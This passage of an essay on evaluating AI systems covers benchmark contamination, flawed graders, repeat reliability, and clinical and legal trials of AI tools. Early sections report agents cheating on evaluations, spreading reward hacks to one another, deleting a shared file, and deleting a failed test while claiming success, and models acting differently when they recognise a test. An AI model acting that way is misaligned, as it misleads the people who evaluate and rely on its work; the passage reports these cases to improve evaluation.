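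Evaluators can't use these rates to correct a benchmark score, for example by subtracting 8% from Gemini 4 Neon's results. Gray Swan's scenarios test whether an agent takes a shortcut when one is available, and other tests may offer more or fewer shortcuts. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes harm that wouldn't necessarily raise a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

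Cheating also depends on what agents are told and what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Evaluators who run many agents at once should therefore give each one a separate workspace, or one agent's discovery of a cheat could affect hundreds of results meant to be independent.

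Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

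### Wrong answer keys and graders that accept anything

Errors in an answer key usually lower the scores of competent systems, but they can also help expose a leaked test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The reference answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 questions. A system that solved all 99 correctly would therefore match the key on only 83. One that matched it on 94 would have to share at least 11 of the errors, which would strongly suggest that it had seen the key. The error rate may differ in other subjects, so experts who haven't seen the official answers need to review medical and legal keys separately.

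An automatic grader can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The rule would accept the reply that the capital is Madrid and not Paris. Measures of agreement between graders can't reveal this fault, because there is only one grader and it gives the same result every time.

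Comparing a scoring rule's verdicts with people's can reveal that the rule is faulty. In one test that Caban cites, a grader that searched for set phrases agreed with human annotators barely more than chance, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.049, while the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.835. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

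An easier check is to submit work that should fail, as Hua and colleagues did in their audit of APEX-SWE. The simplest version is to run an agent that does nothing. Caban cites a study in which such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, presumably because the grader compared the final state of a database with the correct one and many tasks required no change. A score of 50% on those tasks would be much less impressive than it looks.

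### Altered medical questions

Multiple-choice questions can give away the answer through their format. Evaluators can test for this by showing a system the options without the patient's case. Guessing among five options would average 20%, so a system that scored 40% would be using cues in the options or remembering the questions.

Another check removes the answer a system might recognize. In 2025 Bedi and colleagues took questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A doctor who knew the right treatment would notice it was missing and choose the new option. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and by about 38 points for the model that lost the most.

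Memorization is one possible reason for the drop, but the altered questions are also harder because a system has to reject every other option instead of recognizing the right one. Models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in the exams in their training data. The small drop for DeepSeek-R1 shows that a system could answer most of the altered questions. Evaluators could separate these explanations by giving both versions to doctors and by adding "none of the other answers" to unaltered questions, where choosing it would be wrong.

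Those models are now outdated, and the closest evidence on models from late 2026 concerns simple questions outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a crucial change to a familiar puzzle and solved the original version. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, though many prompts, such as those asking the model to count objects in a picture, had no familiar version to fall back on. Current models still make this kind of mistake, but these results can't show how often it would affect a diagnosis. A hospital can find out for the system it is considering by altering a few hundred exam questions and having doctors check them.

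Agents can also exploit cues in a task's format. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which a program had to work out from data which variables caused others. The test generator happened to list causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The code looked ordinary, so a reviewer could have found the problem only by checking how the data had been generated. Shuffling the variables would have removed the cue.

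### Behavior that changes during a test

A model that recognizes a test might take more care than usual, follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that the best models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, so evaluators can check by running the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one made to resemble a real request. If the results differ, the score from the realistic version is the better guide to performance at work. If they don't differ, the model may still have recognized both as tests.

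Records of ordinary use provide a further check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2%, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. An agent's own report that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. A firm could compare this 2% rate with the rate in its own trial. A much lower rate in the trial might mean that the model behaved better during the trial, but the firm would first have to make sure that the trial tasks were as difficult as the real ones.

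### Success on every repeat

Two systems can both earn a score of 90% honestly but differ in how consistently they complete the same task. If a system has an independent 90% chance of success on every run, its chance of completing a given task on all eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, it will complete 90% of the tasks on all eight runs. In general, the expected share of tasks completed on all *k* runs is the average of *pᵢᵏ*, where *pᵢ* is the success rate on task *i*. Both systems score about 90% when each task is run once, so evaluators have to repeat tasks to distinguish them.

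How a firm should use the system depends on whether its failures are consistent or occasional. If it always fails on commercial leases, the firm can give those to a lawyer. If it fails only occasionally, the error could be in any lease, but running the system twice may expose it because the two drafts will often disagree.

Humanity's First Exam measures whether models can repeat a correct answer. Its prompts form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names or pictures. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and estimated from the results the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

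GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its runs were independent, sixteen would all succeed only 70% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in certain prompts. Four runs of the same prompt all succeeded 97.5% of the time, barely less often than one run did. When this model failed a prompt, it nearly always failed it every time. Averaged over all 18 models, consistent failures accounted for about half of the shortfall, and variation between runs for the other half.

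Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail similar ones, which makes it harder for a firm to keep difficult work away from the system. Across the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four prompts and got the other three right on every run. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. Using one model to check another's work therefore catches fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest.

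Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the 86% figure isn't an estimate of reliability in easy professional work. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the prompts correctly, even though the researchers had kept only prompt families whose original question at least three of the four volunteers solved. The researchers did not ask anyone to answer all four variants repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

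Repeated tests of professional tasks should also vary whatever will vary in use, such as the wording of a request or the person making it. Caban cites a study of simulated customer service in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

### How many clean trials a low error rate needs

Many professional claims concern errors that should be very rare, such as prescribing a drug to which a patient is allergic. The calculation used earlier for five successes out of five also gives *n*, the number of clean trials needed to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *e*:

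*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*).

The last column of the table uses the best model's cost in Harvey's first results, about $51 per task. It excludes the cost of grading.

| Claim about the error rate | Trials needed if none fails | Cost at $51 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | $3,000 |
| Under 1% | 299 | $15,000 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | $153,000 |

Running *n* trials without a failure rules out error rates above about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 trials if none fail, but 473 if one does. The evaluator should fix the number of trials in advance rather than continue testing until the result looks good.

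The trials have to be independent and drawn from the work that the claim covers, so running one prescription request 299 times supports a claim about that request only. The graders also have to notice the errors. If they catch 76% of them, the same as HackDetect's recall for copied solutions, 299 trials with no detected error rule out only error rates above about 1.3%. For errors that could kill someone, it may be best to search for cases that cause them and to add a separate safeguard, such as an automatic allergy check. These cases can reveal a fault but can't show how often errors occur in ordinary work.

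### Multiplying validity across stages

Weaknesses in a test can add up. Caban proposes estimating their combined effect by multiplying the validity of three layers of an evaluation: how well the tasks represent the work, how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and how well graders agree with an independent human standard. In the formula

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃,

layers with values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 give a total of at most 0.42. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, "not a proved theorem", that assumes the failures in each layer are independent.

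The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the three values are the shares of tasks that each layer handles properly, so that the layers spoil 30%, 20% and 25% of the tasks. Then 70% of the tasks are unaffected if the faults overlap as much as possible, and only 25% if they overlap as little as possible. The product, 42%, lies between these extremes and is not an upper limit. Caban is more concerned that models from one company might generate the tasks, play the users and grade the work. Their shared biases could then make each layer look better than it is, and the true total could be lower than the formula suggests.

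The three values also measure different things. Caban defines the first as a comparison of two task distributions, the second as a correlation between simulated and real results, and the third as a measure of agreement, so their product isn't the share of anything. Caban could not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark setups he examined. Four had a fixed-rule grader, for which agreement is undefined, and nobody had published a measurement for the fifth, which relied partly on an AI grader. The estimate of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks also comes from the agent that did nothing on the airline tasks. The formula is a helpful reminder to check every layer, but I would not use it to discount a score or to decide whether a system is safe to deploy.

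Multiplication makes more sense for the stages of an agent's own work. Suppose an agent finds the right file in 95% of cases, extracts the facts correctly in 95% of the cases where it has the right file, and drafts a good lease in 95% of the cases where the facts are right. If a good lease requires all three, the agent's success rate is 0.95³, or about 86%. This calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each rate covers only cases where the earlier stages succeeded.

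Developers often have only separate tests of each stage, and if they multiply those results, they assume that the results carry over to the full task. The product could be too low if the same difficult files cause trouble at every stage, or if the agent notices and corrects an earlier mistake. It could be too high if the drafting test supplied neat summaries but the extraction stage produces messy ones. Running the whole task on a sample of real files avoids this assumption, and the results for each stage can then help the developer find where the failures begin.

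## Testing medical systems with patients and clinicians

Fresh questions and repeated runs can show that a medical system's score isn't the result of memorization or luck. Tests with patients and clinicians are needed to find out whether the system performs as well in actual care. Medicine has more evidence of this kind than law or office work, because hospitals have long run trials and recorded patient outcomes. The table lists the main types of study by how closely they resemble ordinary care.

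| Type of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | Whether a system reaches a known diagnosis when it has to ask for the facts | Whether real patients would supply those facts |
| Members of the public using a system | Whether people judge symptoms better with it than without it | What people do when they are actually ill |
| Clinicians using a system on test cases | Whether its advice improves their decisions, and what happens when the advice is wrong | How they use it in a busy clinic |
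| Supervised use in a clinic | Whether the system works with real patients, and which problems are common | Rare harms, and whether patients do better |
| Randomized trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better when their clinicians have the system | How the system would do alone or in other clinics |

A randomized trial gives the system to some participants, chosen at random. The groups with and without it should otherwise be similar, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system is probably the cause.

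### How MAI-DxO works through a case

The most prominent simulated result of 2026 comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft described in the journal *Science* in October. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

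Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, using an earlier version of the system. A case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. The system can order a complete blood count, for example, but not "blood work". If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

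MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order tests or give a final diagnosis, and repeats the process after each reply.

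An article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes one of the cases, a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. The panel connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach-bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit, then confirmed scurvy by measuring vitamin C in the blood.

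The panel improves accuracy less than this case suggests. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case for tests and visits. With the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at $4,735 per case. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly avoided unnecessary tests.

Another model graded the diagnoses, accepting any that would have led to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Its grades agreed well with those of Microsoft's physicians (kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the model had been too strict, so lenient grading doesn't explain the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors.

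### The cases and doctors in the comparison

The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients were healthy or had only a minor complaint, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would suspect a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 patients at a family practice have a serious rare disease. A system that detects 83% of them finds about four. If it also wrongly suspects such a disease in 10% of the other patients, it sends about 100 people for unnecessary tests, and only about one in 25 of the patients it flags has such a disease.

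The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the gap between the system and the doctors is smaller there, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. But according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), these cases came from American emergency admissions, which would also leave out some patients, namely those the doctors could safely send home.

The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred them from searching online, because the answers are there, and they had no peers to consult. The 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists attempted an average of 36 cases each and spent about 12 minutes on a case. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. In the 2026 version, doctors who could use textbooks and the internet scored 36%, against 22% for doctors without references. If the two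 groups were otherwise similar, references closed about a quarter of the gap between doctors and MAI-DxO.

As TechCrunch objected, a generalist in a hospital would refer most of these patients to a specialist or discuss them with a team. Nori and colleagues raise the same issue and leave open whether a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole team. A lone generalist is the right comparison for a rural clinic with no specialist within reach, but a teaching hospital needs to know whether the system would improve on its existing team.

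The simulation leaves out several other parts of diagnosis. The gatekeeper describes symptoms accurately and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be embarrassed to mention it. Test results arrive immediately, and an invasive test costs money but causes no pain and poses no risk.

Simulations don't always favor AI systems. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the best specialized medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. The gap may have been smaller for general-purpose models. The best models did better than the experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigor and choice of treatment, but worse on interviewing and clinical notes. The result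 may differ from Microsoft's partly because a psychiatric interviewer has to draw information out of the patient.

Some researchers have tested systems on the records of real patients instead of published cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which *Science* published in April. An OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed emergency patients from the information available at three points, from triage to hospital admission, and matched or outperformed doctors. These records, like the hospital notes that researchers matched to MedQA questions, are more realistic than exam questions, but hospital staff had already questioned and examined the patients.

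### Members of the public with a chatbot

People who consult a chatbot at home have to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the reply. Researchers at Oxford tested how well this works (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

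| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No significant difference from model users |

The exchange failed at two stages. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, well below the models' accuracy when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out important details. Many people then failed to pick the right condition from the suggestions they received, so they identified a relevant one in only about a third of cases. Each stage accounted for roughly half of the loss in accuracy. Better medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss. A system could reduce the first by asking more questions and the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list.

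The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, but these simulations did not predict how the real participants would do. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, which may ask better questions. The participants were also reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too worried to follow the advice. Repeating the experiment with a current model would be fairly cheap, since it needs only the scenarios and volunteers.

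### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Clinicians can supply details that a patient would leave out and can reject bad suggestions, but they also accept some bad ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 licensed physicians whose work included skin conditions. Each completed 16 cases, giving 736 paired decisions. The invitations did not disclose that the model's answers or citations would be wrong in some cases. The physicians became more accurate overall, but wrong answers also misled them.

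The model alone was right on about 86% of the eligible questions. The accuracy of a doctor who uses it can be quite different. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the doctor's accuracy after correct advice and *w* the doctor's accuracy after wrong advice. The accuracy of the two together is

*T* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 92% after correct advice and 40% after wrong advice. With advice from a model that is right 86% of the time, they would get about 85% right, which is 15 percentage points better than on their own but slightly worse than the model alone. More skeptical doctors might get 80% right after correct advice and 60% after wrong advice, so the same model would bring them to only 77%.

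A system's performance on its own and its benefit to clinicians therefore can't be inferred from each other. A hospital planning to give doctors an AI adviser should test its own doctors using the system, and report results separately for cases where the advice was wrong. In the first example above, the overall improvement hides a drop in accuracy from 70% to 40% in those cases.

### AMIE with patients in Boston

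Google's AMIE is designed to interview patients. It asks questions based on the diagnoses it is considering, then summarizes what it has understood and invites corrections. This should reduce the first kind of loss in the Oxford experiment. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, AMIE did about as well as primary care doctors and sometimes better.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit, while a doctor watched live. The doctor could stop the chat if, for example, AMIE might cause harm or the patient became distressed, and corrected any errors with the patient afterward. The patient's own clinician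 received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment.

The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, this rules out a stop rate above about 3%. That is encouraging for a first study, but a clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year could still have up to about 300 that a doctor ought to stop. The number of stops also excludes the smaller errors that doctors corrected afterward.

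AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the appropriateness and safety of treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. With only 100 patients, a moderate difference in the other ratings could have gone undetected.

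The clinicians had AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so the comparison doesn't measure AMIE against clinicians working alone. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. The list may also have influenced the diagnosis in the chart, which would make AMIE look more accurate than it was.

The patients were also easier to interview than the general public. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their primary language. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone. These limits were sensible for a safety study, but they excluded many of the people for whom a text interview is most likely to go wrong. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the chats improved anyone's health.

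Google is working on that question through a randomized study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as under way. Microsoft has also begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

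### Fewer recorded errors at Penda Health

The most complete evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o as the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green mark means that the model flagged no problems, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician always makes the decision.

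*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the introduction of an AI decision-support tool at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

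The published results give the relative reduction in each type of error and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The absolute reduction in the error rate is one divided by that number. Dividing the absolute reduction by the relative reduction gives the approximate error rate without the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool (derived) | With the tool (derived) |
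|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These are useful improvements, but the physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits where the clinician had the tool. They worked only from the records, so some of these errors may have been gaps in the notes. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits and found a larger, 22% reduction in treatment errors. Relying on the AI judge alone would have led Penda to overstate the benefit compared with the physicians' ratings.

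In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda's safety reports identified no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

The tool needed a lot of management support. In the first month, clinicians who had it left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and they left alerts unresolved even less often. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and that campaign. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyze it.

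### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Penda then took part in a study designed mainly to find out whether patients do better when clinicians use the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in 2026, reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had used the tool for one patient could apply what they learned to the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from a set of possible events.

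Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. A ratio above 1 means the result was more likely with the tool.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
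| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The raw figures for treatment failure slightly favor the control group, but the adjusted ratio favors the tool. This is probably because the two groups were distributed very differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, treatment without the tool fails for 4% of patients at a clinic in a poor district and 1% at another clinic, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. If three-quarters of the AI group but only a quarter of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics.

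The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but it is too uncertain to show a benefit. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, none of which independent reviewers attributed to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. In a separate review of 1,000 red alerts, experts judged the model's advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

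The same review shows that this result reflects the clinicians' behavior as well as GPT-4o's advice. Experts considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Without the coaching Penda had provided earlier, much of the good advice presumably had no effect. The trial can't show how patients would have done if the officers had followed all the advice, or if the model had treated patients without a clinician.

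Sometimes both the AI tool and the clinician are essential. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who heard an infant's heart murmur through her stethoscope, which the tool could not have done. She said that without the tool's prompting, she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The trial may understate what such a tool can do. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from using AI Consult. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than at many other clinics. GPT-4o was already outdated when the results appeared. A newer model might give better advice, but its effect would still have to be tested because officers might ignore the advice.

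### Better notes and healthier patients

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasizes that the quality of clinicians' decisions improved. The main evidence is what officers wrote in the record, and a tool that reads notes and points out gaps can improve the notes without changing the care. For example, an officer who had already asked about a fever might, when prompted, write down the answer. The trial found no clear benefit on measures that depended less on how the notes were written, such as correct use of antibiotics or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

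Reducing errors may have little effect on a short-term outcome, because most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the trial, 98% had no treatment failure. If a tool reduced treatment errors by 7 percentage points, as in the earlier Penda study, and one error in 50 caused a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, from 20 to 18.6 per 1,000. It would need even more if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar outcomes.

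Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure mainly prevents heart attacks and strokes years later. Other benefits depend on things the clinic doesn't control, such as whether a patient can afford the medicine. Researchers can sometimes get around these problems by using an intermediate measure that other studies have already linked to health, such as blood pressure. Judging whether a written plan is appropriate is a weaker substitute, and researchers who rely on it should claim only that the plans improved.

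### Which medical claims have criterion evidence

The best-supported claim is only that AI Consult with GPT-4o improves the diagnoses and treatment plans that Penda's clinical officers record. Two large studies with randomly assigned clinicians support it. Researchers have also measured treatment failures directly, but they have not proven that the tool prevents them.

Early evidence suggests that AMIE can interview selected patients before an appointment while a doctor watches, and that its suggestions usually include the diagnosis clinicians later settle on. There is evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose past cases when given the answers and test results it requests, but its ability to help living patients is still under study. None of these studies shows that a system is competent as a doctor, because no system in them did all of a doctor's work, which includes examining patients, following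 them over time and deciding when to ask for help.

There is also no AI equivalent of the research linking doctors' exam scores to their patients' deaths. Each of the clinical studies tested one system, so none can show whether a higher benchmark score means better care. Penda would be a good place to find out, because AI Consult can run on different models. Penda could randomly assign its clinicians models with different benchmark scores and have physicians rate the visit records without knowing which model was used. A few thousand rated records could show whether the models with higher scores lead to fewer errors, though detecting differences in patient outcomes would take far more visits.

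## Testing legal systems on real matters

Penda's researchers could phone patients two weeks after a visit and ask whether they felt better, but a law firm that did the same with its clients would learn very little about the quality of its work. Most civil disputes settle, often on confidential terms, so no judge rules on the lawyer's work. When a case does reach a ruling, a client with a weak case will probably lose even with excellent advice. Other mistakes take years to surface. For example, nobody may read the deposit clause in a lease closely until the tenant moves out. Researchers can seldom examine the files, because lawyers have to keep clients' affairs confidential and legal privilege protects much of their advice. Economists call a service a credence good when buyers struggle to judge its quality, and Lawfare uses the term to explain why legal work costs so much.

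Evaluators therefore have to rely on partial measures of quality.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a supervising lawyer | Whether an experienced reader would send the work out | The reviewer may miss an omission, and another reviewer may disagree |
| Citation accuracy | Whether the sources exist and support the text | A memo can cite only real cases and leave out the one that controls |
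| Acceptance by a court | Whether a filing got past a clerk or judge | Busy courts also accept defective filings |
| The client's result | Whether the client got the money or kept the home | It also depends on the facts, the opponent and the judge |
| Malpractice claims | Some errors that cost a client dearly | Harmed clients may never notice or sue, and claims can take years |

Expert review is the easiest of these to arrange. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) recruited four attorneys who specialized in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury, and gave each ten chatbot conversations based on a real court case. The attorneys judged whether the chatbot got the law right and whether its service met professional standards. Open questions like these let reviewers raise problems that a rubric's author never considered. But each conversation appeared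 beside the researchers' labels, which may have nudged the attorneys toward agreeing. Reviewers should give their opinions before they see anyone else's.

### Defective cases that a court accepted

A court can enter a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts. In 4% of the cases, a defect should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The amount should have been lower in 10%, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. A case could have more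 than one of these kinds of fault.

In a sample of 92 requests, six had a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on any of the grounds the audit covered. If a debt buyer had used an AI agent to draft its filings in that court, a perfect acceptance rate would have been almost no evidence of the agent's competence.

Even this audit needed some judgment. Three trained law students checked each case against seven requirements, and the researchers used the majority view. The students' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.77 on five requirements, and they found no failures on the other two. The requirements were mostly factual, such as whether a sworn statement supported the date of the last payment. Lawyers would presumably disagree more about whether a client should have settled.

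Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. They tested it with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement, on average, and about a quarter faster. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The results for the most serious defects are less impressive. Students with the assistant correctly rejected 82% of the cases with a fatal defect, compared with 73% for those without it, but there were only 11 such cases, so the difference is a single case. The assistant more clearly reduced the share of valid cases that students wrongly rejected, from 18% to 9%. These percentages imply that, even with the assistant, only about a third of the cases students rejected had a fatal defect, so a court would still need an attorney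 to check each rejection.

### Trials with law students

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz has helped run three randomized trials that measure how AI tools affect students' legal work. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo in the summer of 2023. Each student could use GPT-4 for some of the tasks, and the graders did not know which.

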